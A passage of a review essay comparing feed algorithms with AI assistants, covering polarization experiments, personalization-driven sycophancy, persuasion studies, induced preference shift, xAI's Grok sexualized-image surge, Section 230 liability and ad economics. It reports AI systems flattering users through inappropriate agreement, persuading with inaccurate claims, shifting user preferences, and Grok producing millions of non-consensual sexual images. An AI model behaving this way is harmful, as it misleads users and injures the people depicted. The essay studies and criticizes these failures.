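A more serious objection is that Facebook altered the ordinary feed used as the comparison. After the election, it took temporary measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of these "break-glass" measures during the experiment, none of which Guess and colleagues had reported. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the period when the measures could have been active.

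The size of that drop matters for one of the main findings of Guess and colleagues, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures covered only part of the experiment. Still, anyone who cites the study as evidence that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation is relying partly on ranking measures that Facebook later switched off.

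Guess and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

The objection weakens the results on attitudes less. Both groups in the like-minded experiment used Facebook during the same emergency, so the comparison is still fair. But both saw unusually clean feeds, and cutting like-minded content might have mattered more in a feed with more falsehoods.

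### YouTube, with automated accounts and with people

A stronger version of the hypothesis, the "rabbit hole", holds that YouTube's recommendations become more extreme as a person keeps watching. Researchers have tested it with automated accounts that watch chosen videos and record what YouTube suggests next. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, though the rise in extremity from one video to the next was slight. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the viewing histories of real people and then switched them to moderate videos. The recommendations soon stopped reflecting any extremist viewing in those histories.

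Audits of YouTube have reached opposite conclusions about which way its recommendations lean. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* based its conclusion on 360 accounts in six groups, from far left to far right. Brown and colleagues had real users click through recommendations from their own accounts and found a centre-right tilt for everyone. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a Republican tilt that the videos' engagement figures didn't explain. Whichever way each platform leans in a given year, a tilt that reaches everyone is a different problem from a filter bubble, which would push each side further in its own direction.

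Automated accounts can't show whether recommendations change people's beliefs, so Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and recruited people to use it. Participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. The researchers gave one group two suggestions from each side, and gave the other group four suggestions, three of which matched the side of the video the person had just watched. Another experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that became steadily more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

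With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced ones, about what random clicking would produce, and the share that liberals chose was 6 points higher. Their opinions barely changed. The few clear effects on policy views were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The videos could persuade people, since moderates whose first video was liberal ended up with measurably different views from those whose first video was conservative. Making the later recommendations somewhat more one-sided added little to that effect.

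The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on a small number of vulnerable people.

### Two experiments in which the feed did change opinions

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how hostile the feed was rather than the politics of its sources. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American X users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperating with the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about one post in ten did.

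After three days with normal feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, while others had more hostile posts added. Separate control groups kept their usual feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

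The researchers equate the shift in warmth to about three years of the long-run change in how Americans feel about the other party. The margins of error are wide, and both estimates for warmth barely exclude zero. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey. But the two experiments shifted feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, and about three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. The feed changes also had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. Milli and colleagues' audit had found that Twitter's ranking amplified partisan hostility, and this result suggests that the company could remove a lot of it without losing much engagement.

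These results contradict the ones from Facebook less than they seem to. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 points, a 2-point change is 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for Nyhan and colleagues to have ruled out. Politics also made up about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw, compared with 7% for the median Facebook user. It is harder to explain why attitudes didn't change when Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half. Rude language is not the same as partisan hostility, though, and there may have been little of either to remove.

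The other experiment compared X's own algorithm with a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on one feed or the other for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants had already been using the chronological feed, which X offered as an option, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

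Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or dislike of the other side.

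Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the conservative activists some people followed after the algorithm showed them their posts. Those accounts would still appear in their chronological feeds after the algorithm was switched off. This matters for the Facebook results because Guess and colleagues could only switch the algorithm off. If years of ranking had already shaped whom people followed and what they believed, three months without it would not undo that. The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

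The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift beliefs, but weak evidence for a filter bubble. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, so Democrats saw more from the other side. Opinions probably changed because X applied a slant to everyone's feed, and the slant seems to have worked mainly on people already inclined to agree.

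### Agreement in place of selection

A user who asks an assistant about the minimum wage can get the case for and against it in one reply, regardless of whom they follow. The assistant narrows what the user sees if it tailors its answer to stored information about them and endorses a view it would otherwise have questioned.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define this kind of personalization precisely. A language model assigns a probability to each next word $w_t$ given the words before it. In a personalized model, the probability also depends on the user $U_i$:

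$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \quad \text{becomes} \quad p(w_t \mid w_{<t},\, U_i)$$

Developers can personalize an assistant through further training or, with less computation, through a stored profile or memory. By analogy with feeds, the paper lists reinforced biases and polarization among the risks. It lists better service for people outside the cultural mainstream among the benefits. These are arguments about what could happen, and the paper includes no experiment.

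In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured "inappropriate agreement", which means endorsing a claim or a self-assessment that calls for correction or at least a qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw such agreement, each in the voice of one of 953 fictional people, and sent them to 14 models from five companies. The messages were sent either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the person or a long earlier conversation. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

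| Placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +7.0 |
| Own profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.5 |
| Own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |

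The models agreed more when the profile fitted the user, while someone else's profile had only a small effect, so the presence of a profile alone isn't the problem. Personal conversation had a separate effect, even when it came from a different fictional person, so a chatty history may lower a model's standards regardless of what it reveals about the user.

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given a profile, but the increase varied widely, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A company can therefore give an assistant a profile without much loss of candour, at least on this test. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with people who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for people who seemed open to it. Critics of filter bubbles had feared the same pattern from feeds, with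 the people who most need a second opinion being the least likely to get one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the profile's effect with two possible sources of agreement in training. In three public datasets of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable of two responses only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the agreement was often warranted. When the team trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that emphasized the opposite. The profile had the largest effect they measured, but this ranking is loose because the three parts of the study used different models and materials.

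The people and profiles were invented, and each test consisted of a single reply, so no real person's beliefs could be affected. The tests therefore show transfer from feeds to assistants in the models tested, but transfer in products is still a prediction. The cause is clearly present in Muse, which has memory and access to users' profiles. The 14 models tested included Llama 3.1 70B, the starting point for Meta's characters, but not the model behind Muse.

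### What people ask for

Users also narrow conversations themselves. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao compared ordinary web search with conversational search, in which a language model answers questions and the user can follow up. Participants asked more one-sided questions when using conversational search. The bias grew when the researchers gave the model an opinion that matched the participant's own.

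Selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that supports what one already thinks, can happen without personalization. A list of search results shows some headlines the user didn't ask for, but a direct answer to a leading question may contain nothing unexpected, and the user's next question then builds on that answer. If the assistant also has a user profile that makes it more likely to agree, the two effects could add up, although Sharma and colleagues didn't test that combination.

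Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed that one-sided conversations about everyday decisions don't necessarily leave people further apart. But politics, like the personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' study, also involves the user's self-image, and neither study settles which effect would be stronger.

### When an assistant sets out to persuade

Feed experiments change what people see. An assistant can also argue with people and answer their particular objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

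The conversations changed opinions, and the size of the change depended mainly on how the developers had prepared the model. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given better instructions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual and the size of the model mattered less. The most effective approach was to supply a lot of information.

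The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, though nobody had asked for false statements. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many relevant facts runs out of true ones, and a listener mid-conversation can't easily tell which claims are false. This is another case of over-optimization. A company that only asked users whether an argument had convinced them would not notice the drop in accuracy.

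The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which general assistants normally don't have. The results show that conversation can change beliefs, but not that Meta AI or Muse changes them. They also point to a danger other than the filter bubble. Since tailoring adds little to persuasion, an assistant with a political slant could push all its users in the same direction without knowing anything about them, as X's feed did in 2023. This is unlikely unless someone trains or instructs the assistant to take sides, or it picks up a slant by accident and nobody corrects it.

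### Making people easier to please

So far, any change in the user has been a side effect. A system can also have an incentive to bring it about. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, starts from the fact that recommendations alter tastes as well as serve them. They call the resulting change an induced preference shift. A system trained for long-run engagement chooses each item $a_t$ to maximize the total reward

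$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, u_t), \qquad u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t)$$

where $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences at step $t$ and $f$ describes how an item changes them. The total can be raised by finding items that suit the user, or by changing the user to suit the items.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone enjoys 60% of a varied selection of videos. They would enjoy only 50% of a stream of angry political videos at first, but after ten of those their taste would change and they would enjoy 90%. Over ten videos, they would enjoy 6 from the varied selection and 5 from the angry stream. Over a hundred, they would enjoy 60 from the varied selection and 86 from the angry stream. A system trained over the longer period would learn to change the person's taste. Its engagement figures would look excellent, and they would be accurate, because the person would now enjoy the videos.

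Carroll and colleagues argue that making a system short-sighted, so that it considers only the next item, is not enough, because it would still shift users' preferences without aiming to. They propose using past behaviour to model how users change, predicting the shifts that a new system would cause, and penalizing the system for shifts outside a range that its designers consider safe. In their tests, the penalized systems avoided manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable, and still produced engagement. The hard part is deciding which shifts are unwanted, because a good teacher also changes what people enjoy.

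Whether an assistant has this incentive depends on how its maker trains and selects it. Meta's character team optimized one response at a time, which does little to reward a model for changing a user over time. But the team then chose among models with week-long A/B tests, which would favor a model that had made people easier to please by the fourth day. Induced preference shift is therefore a predicted failure for these characters, arising more from selection than from training. It becomes more likely if companies start to reward models for results over whole conversations or months of use.

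### From feeds to conversations

Personalization probably narrows exposure less in an assistant than in a feed, at least for people who want to hear another view. They can ask for the strongest case against their own position and get it in seconds, and the best of Bhattacharjee's models hardly changed its answers to suit the user. But most people won't ask, so a lot depends on how candid the assistant is by default.

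The link from exposure to belief looks stronger for assistants than for feeds. A single conversation with a persuasive model moved political opinions, while three months of altered Facebook feeds had no measurable effect on them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody had designed the Facebook feeds to persuade, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. Political posts were a small share of a feed that people skimmed, whereas someone who asks an assistant about politics spends the whole conversation on it and gets answers to their own doubts.

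The null results from Facebook and YouTube are therefore a poor basis for predicting that assistants will have no effect on beliefs. They concern the link that differs most between feeds and conversation, and they come from experiments that mostly changed the mix of sources. They are more useful as a guide to studying the question. Researchers worried about like-minded sources for years before experiments suggested that hostility and a common slant mattered more, and a focus on agreeable assistants could likewise overlook more important factors. A company with a memory feature could test whether it affects beliefs by leaving it off for a holdout group and comparing that group's beliefs with other users'.

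## Other people's posts: spread, gaming and legal responsibility

Flattery and one-sided answers can arise with only a company, a model and a user, but some feed failures also require other people. Publishers and politicians write posts to suit the ranking rule, and readers share those posts with people who never asked for them. These failures can recur in an assistant only if outsiders can influence what it shows or if its output reaches an audience.

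### Writing for the ranking rule

A publisher can adapt to a feed without knowing its weights by watching which of its posts do well and making more like them. After Facebook's 2018 change, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading best, which gave publishers a reason to produce more of it. Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People Are Guilty of Saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals got little attention.

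Political parties in Europe told Facebook similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. This is one team's estimate about its own posts, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents. But some parties that had turned negative worried about the long-term effects on democracy, so they seem to have disliked what they were doing. A party that stayed positive on its own risked losing reach to its rivals.

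An A/B test is likely to miss this kind of adaptation, because publishers write the same posts for the test and control groups and have little reason to change them until the new rule applies to most of their readers. Facebook's tests before the launch could therefore measure how users reacted to existing posts, but not how publishers would change their posts.

Creators can also leave. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz criticize recommender designers for choosing the best item for each user without considering how that choice affects everyone else. In their example, a platform has eight users and two creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users leaves. If the platform sends all users to their favourite, the second creator leaves, and that creator's three fans can then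 be sent only to the first, whose work suits them less.

In an example with invented numbers, each user values their favourite creator at 10 and the other creator at 4. The exception is one of the first creator's five fans, who values the second creator at 9.

| | First period | Every later period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 8 × 10 = 80 | 5 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 62 |
| The borderline fan gets the second creator | 7 × 10 + 9 = 79 | 79 |

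The platform gives up one point at the start and gains 17 in every later period. Boutilier and colleagues propose designing recommenders with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good overall result.

The example assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and that creators can only stay or leave. Boutilier and colleagues list the lack of strategic behaviour among its unrealistic features. On Facebook, publishers and political parties stayed and changed what they posted. The general lesson still applies to them, because a ranking rule affects both what people post and what readers see.

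### How resharing multiplies exposure

Resharing lets a post travel well beyond its author's followers. Suppose that $N$ people see a post at first, that each viewer reshares it with probability $r$, and that each reshare puts it in front of $k$ new people. Each round of viewers then produces $R = rk$ times as many new viewers, and the total audience is

$$N(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-R} \qquad \text{if } R < 1$$

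With $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, a post that 0.5% of viewers reshare reaches 2,000 people. A post that 0.9% reshare reaches 10,000, which is five times as many people for less than twice the reshare rate. If $R$ is 1 or more, the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people. In real networks that happens sooner than you would expect from the formula, because friends have many friends in common.

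Ranking affects $k$, since the system decides how many of a resharer's friends see the post. Creators try hard to raise $r$ because, under the formula, making a post slightly more provocative can greatly increase its audience. The same effect helps useful posts spread, which fits the finding from the 2020 election experiments that people whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news.

### Where assistants meet an audience

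A private chat with an assistant has one reader and no posters competing for rank. The user can copy a reply into a post, but it then spreads as the user's post, and the assistant gains nothing from writing something provocative. Gaming by posters and viral spread are therefore not expected in a private conversation that draws on no outside material. They can return in four situations, each of which has one of the causes that such a conversation lacks.

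Assistants that reply in public threads, as Grok does on X, have an audience beyond the person asking. That person may choose a request because it will amuse or shock the other readers.

Marketplaces of user-made characters bring back competition. On Meta's apps, a designer who wants a large following can make a character needy or flirtatious. If Meta recommends characters by how much people chat with them, such designs would probably spread the way angry posts did. Meta caps each character's share of the training conversations, which offers some protection by keeping a single popular character from dominating what the next model learns.

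Site owners compete too when an assistant searches the web before answering. They have long written pages to rank well in search engines, and they have the same reason to write for an assistant that reads a few pages and summarizes them. The incentive is stronger with Muse, which can also make purchases, because a seller could gain a sale by influencing the software without persuading the customer. This kind of gaming is a predicted failure for Muse.

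Once someone posts a generated image to a feed, the assistant's output has an audience again. Image generation also increases the supply of posts, because a user can make a new one by typing a few words. X combined image generation with public replies at the end of 2025, which led to the best-documented failure of an assistant inside a social platform.

### Grok before the surge

The background comes mainly from a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Elon Musk spent much of his time at xAI trying to make Grok more popular. Two people said he promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

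xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material in the same period. It had once told staff who labelled Grok's outputs to skip such material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that instruction and asked staff to sign a waiver accepting exposure to disturbing content. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

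xAI also released companion characters. The Post obtained and verified their instructions, which told a character named Ani to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to be extremely jealous. Another companion was to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. De Freitas and colleagues could not establish what caused the emotional appeals in other companion apps, but in Grok's case the company had asked for possessiveness in writing.

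Two people said that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mainly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which does not work on an image that Grok has just made. X's safety staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of the year, and in early December three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. There was also a public warning in June, when a post on X about Grok's edits of women's photos had more than 27 million views.

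### Nine days and 4.4 million images

Paying users could already tag Grok's account under a photo and have it post an edited version in reply. In December 2025 X opened image generation to everyone. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, based on counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

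The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, separately estimated how many of these images were sexual.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Method | One AI model found women, another found sexual content, and staff checked a selection | Sorted by a definition that included underwear and swimwear, then extrapolated |
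| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The two results are compatible because CCDH counted more kinds of people over a slightly longer period and the Times used a conservative method. Neither estimate separates images made with the subject's consent from those made without it.

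The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. CCDH's definition of "sexualized" was broader than nudity, so Musk's statement that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" did not answer its finding. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the estimate as a minimum and calls all of the images child sexual abuse material, which goes beyond what CCDH measured.

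The public setting probably helped the practice spread, because each edited photo appeared in a thread where other users could see the request and result and copy the idea. A woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photo of herself on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a sexual version, according to court filings described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

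Keeping an image in a private chat protects the user's audience more than it protects the person depicted. Another plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from photos of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X. Private use removes the viral spread, but an image with only one viewer can still cause serious harm.

### What X gained and what it changed

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on January 6 that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other events could have contributed. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. By then the scandal was also giving Grok a lot of publicity.

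On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply. The following week, X barred everyone from asking the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. xAI promised to block such images in the app wherever they were illegal, but the Post found that American users could still make them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

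X therefore placed its first and strictest restrictions where the audience was largest. This reduced the failures that depend on spread, but much of the private harm remained.

### Motives

The launch to all users, Musk's posts, the number of images and the later restrictions are on the public record or were measured directly. The Post also verified the companions' instructions. The accounts of "user active seconds", the warnings and the size of the safety team each come from two unnamed sources. Several details from different teams are consistent, which makes the accounts more credible. Neither X nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions.

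Former employees believed that xAI had accepted the risk of sexual images for the sake of engagement. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, makes the same allegation in court, calling weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. No published document shows that xAI opened the image tool to raise a metric. The reported metric also fits the companions better than the image tool, since a user who asks for one edit in a public thread spends very little time talking to Grok.

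Grok's harmful output has spread publicly. For the comparison with feeds, how that happened matters more than why Grok's safeguards were weak. Engagement targets could plausibly have caused the weak safeguards, but this is unproven.

### Regulators, lawsuits and the company's answer

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. The Commission is examining whether X broke the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. She argues that they should cover Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. If the Commission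 disagreed, a platform could avoid assessing an assistant's risks by treating it as a separate product.

Private plaintiffs acted first in the United States. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images made from their photos. In September, a federal judge refused to pause the proposed class action that includes the woman from South Carolina, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

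Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia objects to Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The state also argues that limiting the tool to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable, and that X misled the public in January about what it had fixed. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

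xAI is now part of SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. It told Rankin that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool, and said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections and reports offenders to the police. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first case against a user, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. It has also gone to court to block a Minnesota law against apps that "nudify" photos. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) agrees with the company that the law is too broad, but reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent.

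### Who is responsible for the words

The company's defence places responsibility on the user, as American law mostly does for ordinary posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Reason explains that a person who defames somebody on Facebook isaccountable for it, rather than Meta.

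Section 230's protection covers only other people's content. A company that creates or helps develop the unlawful part of a post can be liable for it. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the law professor Goldman describes a case in which a Missouri state senator reposted a false claim on X that a man photographed in handcuffs was an illegal immigrant who had shot people at a parade. The senator added a demand to close the border. A federal court held in 2025 that Section 230 did not protect the words the senator had added. Goldman agreed, but thought the legal claim should have failed because those words were not false.

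American courts disagree about whether a platform contributes anything of its own when it ranks posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide, contrasts two appeals court decisions. In 2019, one court held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested content from the militant group Hamas. In 2024, another court treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child as TikTok's own act, and held that Section 230 did not protect the company.

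An assistant's answer looks much more like the company's own speech than a ranked list of posts does, because the company trained the model, wrote its instructions and published the result. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which runs a companion app, had not used Section 230 as a defence in a lawsuit over its chatbots. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law that would explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230.

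xAI has an argument on the other side, since the user supplies both the photo and the request, and Grok does nothing until someone asks. But when a user uploads a clothed photo and types "Remove her clothes", the part of the result that breaks the law is the part that Grok draws. That favours holding the company responsible, possibly alongside the user. The Tennessee case could test the argument, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. The states have chosen a route that may partly avoid it, because a company's statements about its own safeguards are its own words whoever made the images.

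Courts had reached no general rule by late 2026. In March, a federal court in California let a case against Meta continue on the theory that its generative advertising tools could make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court had to assume the allegations were true at that stage and that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. In July, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She relied on ordinary defamation law and left new questions about AI for later. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped the case.

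A Munich court went further in May 2026, holding Google directly liable for an AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, that wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. A search engine that lists links is normally liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without search. The court did not extend this protection to the overview, because it contained claims that appeared on none of the pages it cited and because users could manage without it. Google was liable even though readers could have checked the sources. When the court announced the ruling, Google could still appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case.

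An Illinois court had ruled for Google in October 2025 when a man complained about articles in its search results, because other people had written the articles. The two countries' laws differ, but the comparison shows how a company's legal responsibility can change when it moves from listing other people's pages to writing its own answer.

In the United States, the change may matter most early in a lawsuit, when Section 230 has often let platforms end cases cheaply. In August a federal appeals court ruled, in the youth-harm litigation against Meta, that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it this protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will remove lawful posts to avoid the expense of longer lawsuits. A longer case also lets plaintiffs demand internal documents from the maker of an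 assistant. Such documents could show whether anyone at xAI weighed the safeguards against "user active seconds".

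## Advertising and the flow of data between chat and feed

A company tracks a metric such as "user active seconds" partly because it expects more time spent to bring in more revenue, and in a feed it usually does. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* describes Meta's business as a loop in which content drives engagement, engagement drives ad views, and advertisers pay for the attention. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. Together, these increases raised ad revenue by a third, to $55 billion out of $56.3 billion in total revenue.

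When people engage for longer, Meta can show them more ads, and the behaviour it logs helps it pick ads they will click. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* attributes a 3.5% rise in ad clicks on Facebook in late 2025 to changes that included a larger ad model and longer histories of user behaviour.

### What one more message is worth

An assistant costs more to run per minute of use than a feed, because a large model has to compute every reply. Whether an extra message pays for itself depends on where the revenue comes from. In an example with invented numbers, a reply costs 0.5 cents to compute, while an extra minute in a feed brings in 1 cent from each of two ads and costs 0.1 cents to serve, for a gain of 1.9 cents.

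| Source of revenue | A message that gains money | A message that loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $20 a month | Makes renewal 0.05 percentage points likelier: 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 cents | Comes from someone who would renew anyway: −0.5 cents |
| 5% fee on purchases | Makes a $50 purchase 1 percentage point likelier: 2.5 − 0.5 = +2.0 cents | Comes after the purchase: −0.5 cents |
| Ads under answers, $3 a click | A shopping question, with an ad that 1% of users click: 3.0 − 0.5 = +2.5 cents | An ordinary question, with such an ad only one time in ten: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 cents |
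| Better-targeted ads in a feed | Reveals a new interest, which adds 0.05 cents to the value of each of 20 later ads: 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 cents | Repeats a known interest: −0.5 cents |

Almost any extra minute in the feed makes money, whatever the person is looking at, while revenue from an assistant depends more on the subject of the conversation. A company guided by revenue would have little reason to prolong every conversation, but it would gain by steering conversations towards shopping or personal details.

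The result also depends on the price of computing. If a reply cost a tenth as much, the ordinary question with an occasional ad would earn 0.25 cents instead of losing 0.2. Longer conversations would then generally be profitable, as longer sessions are in a feed.

### Chats as a signal for the feed

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's text and voice conversations with Meta AI and its other AI features to personalize the posts and ads they see elsewhere on its apps, as Meta (2025) announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*. Someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* explains that the revised privacy policy covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, as well as what other people tell the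 AI about a user.

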